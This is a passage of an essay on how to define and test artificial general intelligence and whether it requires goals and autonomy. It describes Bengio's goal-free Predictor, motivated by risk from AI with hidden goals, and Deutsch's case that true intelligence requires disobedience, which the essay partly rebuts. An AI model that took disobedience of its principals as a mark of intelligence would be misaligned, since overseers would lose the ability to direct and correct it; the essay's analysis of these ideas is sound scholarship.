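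DeepMind's more recent proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), fills in part of the list. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Investigators would test a system on private tasks for each faculty and give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school. The resulting profile would give the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty.

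Burnell and colleagues expect a system that is above the median on all ten faculties to do well in many real situations. This standard is demanding, since only one person in 1,024 would meet it if the faculties were unrelated. People who are good at one tend to be good at others, so the true share is higher, but most people would still fall below the median on at least one. A system that fails this standard may therefore be no less general than a typical person.

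So far the proposal is a plan for measurement, and its profiles describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They treat creativity separately because they think it is hard to measure objectively.

### Ten cognitive domains

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as broad and as skilled as that of a well-educated adult. They score a system on ten domains taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of intelligence, which psychologists derived from about a century of statistical work on how people's test results correlate. Each domain counts for 10% of the score, and a total of 100% means AGI.

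| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

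The questions are often easy for people. A test of memory storage might include a question about what the system discussed with a colleague yesterday. A test of retrieval includes one about Napoleon's campaign in South Africa, which never took place, to check whether the system invents an answer. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and no total score appears to have been published for a later model.

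Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the abilities equally is a choice. It makes speed, which includes reacting quickly to a signal, count as much as all of reasoning. Their definition excludes physical skills and most specialised professional knowledge because it is meant to describe one capable person, not a whole economy. Even so, few people would score 100%, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as the score of somebody who has mastered all the tested abilities, and that is more than having a degree.

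### How a high total can hide a zero

Two AI assistants could each total 90%, one by getting the full 10% in nine domains and nothing for storing memories, the other by getting 9% in all ten. The first could draft an excellent contract for a client on Monday, but on Tuesday it would have no record of the client, the contract or the change she asked for. The second would do everything slightly less well but could keep working for her. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this case, comparing the missing memory to amnesia, and recommend publishing the whole profile of scores alongside the total.

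Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the fault lies in taking an ordinary average, which lets a strength make up for any weakness. One alternative is the geometric mean. It multiplies the ten scores, each written as a fraction of full marks, and takes the tenth root:

(*s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*₁₀)^(1/10)

The balanced assistant still scores 90%, but the forgetful one scores 0, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. To avoid giving every system with a gap a score of 0, Fourati replaces zeros with a very small number. GPT-5 then scores 16%, down from 58% in the slightly earlier results he used.

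That 16% depends heavily on the small number that replaces a zero. The forgetful assistant scores 25% if that number is one millionth and 63% if it is one hundredth. Fourati prefers a measure that averages over many kinds of mean, from lenient to strict, which gives GPT-5 24%. He notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier ARC Prize test, which were between about 10% and 18%. But his measure and ARC-AGI-2 assess different things, so the closeness of their percentages is weak evidence for his formula. Setting a minimum for each domain is safer because it doesn't require deciding how much mathematical ability makes up for poor memory.

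### Scoring GPT-6 Astra

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society compared it against tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. These included Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation, and the coffee test, in which it must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. For the imitation game, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several other proposed dimensions of general intelligence, and it concluded that there is no generally accepted test for AGI.

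Astra's published scores are high but uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests using ordinary computer programs. On three other tests of agents (AutomationBench, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Agents' Last Exam), Astra scored between 41% and 60%. Placing Astra on DeepMind's scale would also require knowing how skilled adults do on the same tasks, because a score of 41% could be higher or lower than nearly all of them would get.

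The AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with another system's work. Within days of the claims about AGI, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A more capable internal model produced the proposed proof, and Astra's part was to formalise and check it.

The table applies each definition to Astra.

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
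|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Untested | Nobody can compute the full measure, and it has no threshold |
| Chollet, as ARC Prize applies it | Yes for learning the ARC-AGI-3 games, untested for "any skill" | The games are a small sample of what people can learn, and the result counts only moves |
| OpenAI's charter | Untested | No study compares Astra with people across most paid work |
| DeepMind's levels | Yes for Emerging, untested for Competent | Weaker models already counted as Emerging, but the higher levels need an agreed list of tasks |
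| DeepMind's faculties | Untested | Several faculties still lack good tests |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No if only the weights can hold memories, otherwise untested | A zero for memory storage limits the total to 90% |

The verdict under the charter could change with more evidence, but one result counts against Astra. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press, reports that Astra can work independently for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. Many employers would want a success rate above 80% before calling a worker "highly autonomous". Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term AGI, told Musser that Astra does only things he could do himself, but does them faster. That might count as outperforming him under the charter. He still thinks it lacks a creative spark, which neither the charter nor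 Hendrycks's ten domains measure directly.

Under Hendrycks's definition, the result depends on whether we test the model alone or an agent built on it. Astra's weights don't change in use, so the model alone would score zero for storing memories and couldn't reach 100% overall. An agent that keeps notes could probably report what it discussed yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues would be suspicious of this, because they regard long contexts and searchable records as "capability contortions", workarounds that hide a weakness. However, their tests measure whether a system can do a task, and good notes may be enough to do it. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools, provided that the human participants get the same tools. Otherwise, a test of memory for historical events, for example, might only show that the system can search the internet.

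Earlier systems also got mixed verdicts. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The evidence supported the claim under definitions based on performance, but not under those based on learning efficiency or a psychological profile, and it was inconclusive under economic definitions. He chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so other judges might reach different results, but the pattern is much the same for Astra.

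### Replacing the term

If the verdict depends this much on the definition, it may be better to stop using the term "general intelligence". In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that the term doesn't fit even humans, who evolved to be good at what they needed to survive and seem general only because they rarely notice what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen is often called the greatest chess player ever, but they think he is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary computer program beats him easily.

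Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis holds that a brain is general because it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right about the fraction, but the word "general" is still useful for distinguishing broad ability from narrow, just as it distinguishes a general practitioner, who can't treat every disease, from a heart surgeon.

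Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as a replacement. Such a system could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure progress by how quickly a system learns a new task. They expect specialists to outperform generalists because resources spent on one task aren't available for another, so they argue, for example, that the same AI shouldn't fold both proteins and laundry.

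Focusing on speed of learning improves on an endless checklist of skills, and it captures what is impressive about Astra's play in unfamiliar games. But SAI is more demanding than most definitions of AGI, since it requires exceeding humans at every human task. It also still requires deciding which tasks matter. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they haven't defined "utility". One meaning they suggest is economic value, which would bring back the difficulty with OpenAI's charter. The case for specialists is an empirical prediction, and Astra is some evidence against it, because the same model is excellent at mathematics and fairly good at operating a computer. A specialist might still do either job better for the same money.

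### Dropping the term

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender want people to stop giving credence to the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They argue that the term has no precise meaning and that its definitions mainly suit the companies trying to build it. In their view, the term makes a program that predicts words well look like a solution to problems such as homelessness and climate change. They also think it excuses neglect of present needs, since a future machine will supposedly provide abundance for everyone. They connect it with a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025.

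Hanna and Bender's description of chatbots as proficient only at predicting words is outdated, but their political objection doesn't depend on it. A government that weakens its laws because it expects AGI should explain which abilities it has in mind and how they would help. Even people in the industry doubt the term. Sam Altman recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age, although he added that it was "sort of" here. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues more narrowly against making AGI the goal of the whole field.

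Even without the term "AGI", a company deciding whether to use an AI agent would still have to judge how broad its abilities are and whether it can learn the job. The company would often learn more by assessing these separately than by deciding whether the agent counts as AGI.

### Why the boundary looks vaguer now

Huxiu's article argues that the dispute over whether AGI has arrived shows that it hasn't, because the dispute would have ended if AI had crossed the threshold. Others conclude from the same dispute that the concept of AGI was always meaningless.

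Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, replies to both arguments that a vague boundary looks vaguer as one nears it. A forest seen from a distant hill has a clear edge, but someone walking towards it meets a few saplings, then scattered trees, and can't point to the step at which the forest began. In 2015 nearly every definition of AGI excluded every existing system, so it hardly mattered that the definitions differed. Now systems satisfy some definitions and not others, so the differences are hard to ignore. We should expect disagreement near the boundary, whether or not a system has crossed it, and this disagreement doesn't show that there is no difference between a calculator and a mind like ours.

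The reply works best when definitions differ in degree, such as whether a system needs to match 50% or 90% of skilled adults, and less well when they measure different things. Aguilera Briones argues that DeepMind's levels, Hendrycks's domains and Chollet's efficiency are separate quantities, and a system could keep improving at paid work for years while remaining a poor learner. The dispute then wouldn't fade as the system moved further from the boundary, and people would have to say which quantity they meant.

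### Fixing the standard before seeing the result

Standards for machine intelligence have often changed after a machine met them. Chess lost much of its standing as a sign of thought after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that the news attracted little attention when GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025. Some of these changes were reasonable. Deep Blue could win at chess but do nothing else, which showed that chess was a poor test of general intelligence. But people who find flaws in a test only when they dislike the result can always avoid changing their minds.

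People can also lower a standard, as Jensen Huang did when he declared that AGI had arrived without mentioning his earlier requirement that it create a billion-dollar company. ARC Prize avoided both mistakes. It announced when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a top score wouldn't prove AGI, so it wasn't changing its standard when it refused to call Astra AGI.

The consultancy Forrester also set its criteria in advance, publishing them for four stages of AGI in August 2025. A year later it declared that Astra met the first, "competent" stage (Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*). The verdict is more credible because Forrester couldn't adjust the criteria to fit the result, but the standard is weak. Forrester defines AGI as software that acts autonomously across domains, yet a system at the first stage needs only to work within one domain under close supervision.

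Forrester accuses the critic Gary Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus helped to write Hendrycks's definition, but when Huang made his claim, Marcus referred to a different test that he had devised with Miles Brundage. Completing eight of that test's ten varied tasks would be strong evidence that a system is general. A judge can shift the standard by choosing among existing ones once the result is known. To rule this out, the judge has to name the standard in advance.

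Suppose a judge plans to apply Hendrycks's ten domains to OpenAI's next model. Before its release, she writes down that the model will count as generally intelligent if it scores at least 90% overall and at least 50% in every domain. She specifies the harness, allows notes, and forbids internet searches on knowledge questions. She keeps the questions private, gives them to a sample of adults under the same conditions, and has two people grade the answers without knowing who or what produced them. If a question turns out to be faulty, she will drop it for both the people and the model.

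If the model then totals 91% but gets only 2 of the possible 10 percentage points for speed, it isn't generally intelligent by her standard. If she decides that speed shouldn't have mattered so much, she can propose a new standard without it, but she should also publish the old verdict. To test the new standard fairly, she should apply it to the next model.

It also matters who judges whether a system meets the definition. Under an agreement from October 2025, an independent panel of experts had to confirm any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, because the declaration would affect what Microsoft was owed. Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) reports that the companies dropped this requirement in April 2026 and switched to fixed dates, so OpenAI's payments now run until 2030 regardless of any decision about AGI. The change removed a financial reason to manipulate the verdict,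 but it also removed the only body with a formal duty to reach one. Aguilera Briones recommends asking who wrote a definition, who gains if a system meets it, who certifies the result and who may revise the threshold. The claims about Astra were announced by people who worked for companies that build AI or sell the chips for it, and nobody outside those companies had a formal role in certifying the result.

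## Whether general intelligence requires goals and autonomy

Anyone setting a standard for general intelligence has to decide whether to require autonomy. OpenAI's charter requires a generally intelligent system to be highly autonomous, while none of the ten domains in Hendrycks's standard measures autonomy.

People who think autonomy matters may be making any of three claims:

- Autonomy is part of general intelligence, so a system without it isn't generally intelligent, whatever else it can do.
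- A system has to act autonomously in order to become generally intelligent.
- Autonomous behaviour is evidence that a system is generally intelligent.

Suppose a professor learned her subject by following her own curiosity for years. A brain injury then leaves her able to answer every question as well as before, but she no longer starts anything herself. If she is still as intelligent as she was, autonomy isn't part of intelligence. She may still have needed autonomy to learn her subject, and her colleagues may have been right to treat her independent projects as evidence of her intelligence.

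### The case that intelligence doesn't require autonomy

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that current language models are generally intelligent. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. No single test settles whether a system has this ability, so they judge machines the way we judge other people, by their words and actions.

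Johnson, writing for the University of California, sets out the three tiers of evidence that the article uses:

- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

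Chen and colleagues think the leading models had already reached the first two tiers. They don't require the third, because few humans reach it.

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes writers responding to the objection that language models lack agency. They accept that the models don't form independent goals, and that coding agents typically start only when a user gives them a task. But they argue that "intelligence does not require autonomy" and compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a source of accurate answers that speaks only when asked. They think autonomy matters for moral responsibility instead. They also answer the objection that models need far more data than children, replying that a chess master who took ten years to learn the game plays just as well as one who reached the same level in a year.

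The chess comparison works for skills that a system already has. But learning is also a cognitive task, and new employees do a lot of it. By the article's definition, a system that couldn't learn a new job would lack an ability that humans have, however good its existing skills were.

The Oracle comparison faces a similar difficulty. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, is puzzled that the article defines general intelligence by what humans can do and then dismisses the demand for a body as bias towards humans. One could likewise ask why the definition leaves out deciding which problem deserves a year's work, since humans do that too. Chen and colleagues could answer that the Oracle would give excellent advice on which problem to choose, and that this judgement is the cognitive part of the task, whether or not the system starts work unasked. On this view, general intelligence requires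 good judgement about goals, but not initiative.

Another commenter, Will Conner, suggests that a generally intelligent system must form new goals in novel situations and pursue them adaptively, and he complains that the article hardly argues against this. The complaint is fair, but his requirement is ambiguous. A system assigned to manage a hospital's supplies might respond to a flood by finding a new delivery route. Finding the route is a new goal in a novel situation, but it serves the job the system already had.

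### Whether good answers are enough

Some critics object to inferring intelligence from behaviour at all. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting on Daily Nous, imagines an enormous table that lists a suitable reply to every possible conversation. It would pass any typed test without being intelligent. This is a good reason to care how a system produces its answers, but it doesn't show that intelligence requires autonomy, because the table would be no more intelligent if a timer made it send messages unasked.

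Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind* that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of their behaviour. He thinks we do have another explanation for language models, because we know that they work by statistical prediction of text. But knowing how developers trained a model doesn't tell us how it solves a particular problem. And if neuroscientists one day explained exactly how brains produce speech, we wouldn't conclude that people had never been intelligent.

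*Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the question itself. It describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so current AI might have it in one sense and lack it in another. If so, whether to count autonomy among those abilities is partly a choice about how to use the word "intelligence". That choice still needs reasons, and one way to find them is to ask whether a system could have all the other abilities without having goals.

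### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to build an intelligent system without goals of its own because he thinks capable AI with hidden goals could be catastrophic. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, the range of actions open to a system. Its example is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but can't act on the world. That person presumably still wants things, so the example doesn't show that intelligence can exist without goals.

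Their proposed "Scientist AI" is meant to make that second separation. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed version of the proposal. That version centres on a Predictor, a network that estimates the probability that a statement is true.

The first step is to rewrite the training data so that it distinguishes facts from what people say. If a company's website says that a drug cures migraines, the data records that the company made this claim. Whether the drug cures migraines becomes a separate question for the Predictor. Suppose it starts with a 20% probability that the drug works, and that the company would make the claim 90% of the time if the drug worked and 60% of the time if it didn't. The updated probability is:

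(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 27%

The claim is weak evidence, so it raises the estimate only a little. The same applies when people write about wanting power or fearing death. The Predictor should learn that people have such goals without imitating them.

The second step is to ensure that training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. Suppose it gives a bank a 90% chance of failing, customers read the forecast and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. If developers rewarded forecasts that came true, training could favour self-fulfilling ones, and the Predictor would in effect be steering events. Bengio and colleagues avoid this by training it on a fixed set of data. A later set could include the bank's failure as an ordinary observation, but the Predictor would get no reward for it.

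Training might still produce a Predictor that systematically underestimated harm. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on that risk, under certain assumptions:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error before training begins, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If at most one in a billion Predictors is dangerous and training multiplies this share by no more than 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. The argument therefore depends on *C* and *R* being small. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect this, such as the many coordinated errors that serious harm would require, but they don't measure either number in a working system. They also set requirements for rewriting the data but don't supply a finished method.

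The proposal therefore describes intelligence without goals coherently, but the Predictor has not been built. If it were built and could answer questions as broadly as an educated adult, that would be strong evidence against two of the three claims, because it would have general intelligence without autonomy and would have acquired that intelligence without acting on the world.

A capable system may need to act, for example to run experiments and look things up. Bengio and colleagues would assign this work to people or to surrounding software whose goals anyone could inspect. The whole system would then have goals even though the Predictor had none. They warned in 2025 that such a predictor would be easy to turn into an agent. A user could repeatedly ask it what to do next to achieve some goal, and report the result of each action. If that worked, the Predictor would supply the understanding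 while the repeated questions supplied the persistence, which suggests that understanding and persistence are separate.

### Sutton's case for goals

In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton calls having a goal "the essence of intelligence". He adopts the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He argues that without a goal, no action is better than any other, so a system cannot learn from experience what it should do.

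When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggests in their interview that language models have the goal of predicting the next word, Sutton replies that this "doesn't change the world". In pre-training, a model's prediction has no effect on the next word in the text, whereas a chess player's move affects what the opponent does.

Sutton is right about pre-training, but developers also train models to produce working programs and correct proofs. He partly concedes this, saying that mathematical systems "are in some way given that goal to find the proof". He thinks mathematics is a special case because its rules are known, whereas a system has to discover how the physical world works.

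Sutton doesn't require a system to choose its own goals. He tells Patel that the reward is "arbitrary" and might be winning for a chess player or nuts for a squirrel. A designer could therefore supply the goal, and a system could be intelligent in his sense without any initiative. His view is closer to that of Chen and colleagues than it first appears, since an oracle that tried to answer accurately would have a goal. His main disagreement is with Bengio, whose Predictor would have no preference about what happens. Sutton says that a system doesn't have a goal if it is "just sitting there predicting".

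In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel replies that imitation is a very short form of reinforcement learning, in which the model guesses one word and gets a reward for accuracy. This doesn't answer Sutton's objection, because the guess still has no effect on what comes next. Patel's better argument is that reinforcement learning from scratch would almost never produce a correct olympiad proof, so there would be nothing to reward. He argues that a model that has imitated human writing succeeds often enough to improve, and later training can make it "a coherent agent with goals". Patel accepts that Sutton has identified real weaknesses, including that models learn poorly on the job and need enormous amounts of data.

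The writer Zvi Mowshowitz is less sympathetic, and thinks Sutton uses words such as "goal" in unusual senses. He also calls the argument a form of essentialism because, in his view, Sutton says language models can never do one thing because they don't do another, and isn't persuaded by examples of models doing both. This criticism is fair if Sutton is predicting what models will be unable to do. If he means only that he won't call such systems intelligent, he is stating a definition, which new abilities can't refute.

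### Deutsch's case for disobedience

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, the physicist David Deutsch (2019) argues that general intelligence requires much more than a goal. He says a general intelligence could learn to win at chess but could also choose not to. It might play the most interesting move instead of the best one, or invent another game. A chess engine can't consider these options, because its designers made it strong by limiting it to moves likely to win. Deutsch wants the opposite kind of program, which he calls a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application".

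His reason is that thinkers create new knowledge by guessing explanations and criticising them. They can't know in advance what they are looking for, so they have to revise their objectives along the way. Someone told to find a faster way of filing paper records, for example, may realise that the real problem is keeping records on paper.

That is a good argument for being able to question a goal, but it doesn't show that a system has to disobey. An obedient assistant could point out the problem with paper and then file the records anyway if its employer insisted. Disobedience can also be unintelligent, as when a program refuses one request in ten at random.

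Deutsch's account of prehistory also makes obedience poor evidence against general intelligence. He describes early societies that trained people to conform so thoroughly that hardly anyone invented anything for hundreds of thousands of years. Yet he thinks people in at least some of these societies had the full mental potential of modern humans. If upbringing can suppress the use of general intelligence without removing it, training might do the same to a model. Deutsch denies that current AI is a suppressed general intelligence, but he needs a reason other than its obedience.

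David Deutsch doesn't think an examination could test for general intelligence. He jokes that a school that taught disobedience would have to give extra credit to pupils who missed the test. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that he proposes looking at a system's history of choosing what matters to it. When Sam Altman asked about a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem, Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing. The explanation alone would be weak evidence, since a model can give a plausible reason for a choice that somebody else made. A record of the problems it had considered and rejected before starting would be stronger evidence.

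### Premises that recent results have overtaken

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus reply to Chen and colleagues that the original definitions of AGI required "autonomous goal-directed behavior" as well as robustness and reliable generalisation. The history doesn't clearly support the claim about autonomy. They cite Legg and Hutter, whose definition requires achieving goals but not choosing them, and Hendrycks and colleagues, whose test doesn't include autonomy.

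They also make several factual claims about current systems, and Sutton made another in his 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital. The table compares these claims with the results described earlier.

| Claim | Evidence | How the claim stands |
|---|---|---|
| Models lack persistent goals | Recent models kept an assigned investment goal for 30 rounds with almost no drift, though several lost it after taking over another model's work | Largely overtaken for assigned goals, but not for goals of their own |
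| Models struggle with long-horizon reasoning | A Claude model found the 3-SAT algorithm in a search of 14 million tokens, but the agent running a café lost track of its orders | Overtaken for some well-defined problems, but not for running a business |
| Models depend on people to formulate, evaluate and correct their work | Astra worked out the aims of unfamiliar games and corrected its own theories, but people chose the games | Weakened for evaluation and correction, but not for choosing the task |
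| Mathematical successes are isolated and may concern obscure problems | The 3-SAT result refuted a central conjecture that had stood for 27 years | Overtaken |
| No system learns a model of its world and then plans with it | Agents wrote programs that modelled unfamiliar games and used them to plan | Overtaken in simple, predictable games |

Sutton's co-founder, Khurram Javed, qualified the last claim by saying that no system does this with abstractions it discovered itself. The programs for the games come close, because nobody told the models which features of a game mattered. But the models had learned from human writing what a wall, a key or a guard is, so Javed could still say that they borrowed their most useful concepts.

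The parts of these claims that still hold up are mostly about who chooses the task. Chen and colleagues accept that models don't form independent goals, but disagree with Marcus and his colleagues about whether this matters for general intelligence. More evidence that models lack such goals therefore wouldn't settle the dispute.

### A silent adviser and a truffle hunter

Two imaginary cases help to show whether general intelligence requires goals and autonomy. The first is an adviser who can answer difficult questions about medicine, law, engineering and music. She learns whatever she needs to answer a question and points out when the question rests on a mistake, but she never speaks or acts unless somebody asks her something. The second is a robot that has hunted for truffles in a forest for ten years. It decides where to search, returns to its charger when it needs to and ignores every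 distraction, but it can't do anything else.

Most people would call the adviser generally intelligent and the robot a specialist, although the robot shows far more initiative. So initiative isn't enough to make a system generally intelligent, and it doesn't seem to be necessary either.

While the adviser works on a question, she is presumably trying to get it right, and she may decide to check a calculation or read another case. Her example therefore doesn't show that intelligence is possible without any goals, and Sutton could accept her as intelligent. To remove even these goals, we would have to imagine her as something like Bengio's Predictor, and we can be much less confident about a mind so unlike ours.

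Her silence would also matter if she needed help to think. Suppose she designed an excellent bridge, but only because an experienced engineer asked her 200 well-chosen questions in the right order. Some of the intelligence behind the bridge would be the engineer's. An investigator could measure this by having engineers and beginners put the same problem to her. If the beginners got equally good designs from her, she would be doing the thinking. If they got much worse ones, she would lack the ability to organise a long piece of work, which is a cognitive task that people do. General intelligence plausibly requires this weak form of autonomy, but that doesn't mean she would also have to choose the task.

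### Autonomy as a way of learning and as evidence

The claim that a system needs autonomy to *become* generally intelligent is harder to judge. Sutton points out that infants learn by trying things and seeing what happens, and that the world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance. Deutsch compares creating an AGI to raising a child, and thinks a stream of external rewards and punishments would be "poison" to it.

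Language models are the obvious counterexample, because they acquired broad abilities from text and tasks that people had chosen. But the people who wrote the text had explored the world for themselves, so the models may have benefited from human autonomy without having any. If so, someone has to explore, but it need not be the system itself. Sutton would still expect a model to fall short where there is no human experience to learn from, as in Javed's example of a drone that flies by echolocation. A fair test would compare systems that gather their own experience with systems that learn only from records, on a skill that no human has.

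Autonomous behaviour can be good evidence of general intelligence even if it isn't part of it. Suppose an investigator expects a generally intelligent system to complete an unfamiliar month-long job without help 50% of the time, and any other system to do so 1% of the time. A success would multiply the odds that the system is generally intelligent by 0.5 / 0.01 = 50. A failure would only roughly halve them (0.5 / 0.99), because many generally intelligent systems would fail too.

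Activity that nobody requested is much weaker evidence, because even a small model like Apertus-8B can fill its free time with boilerplate.
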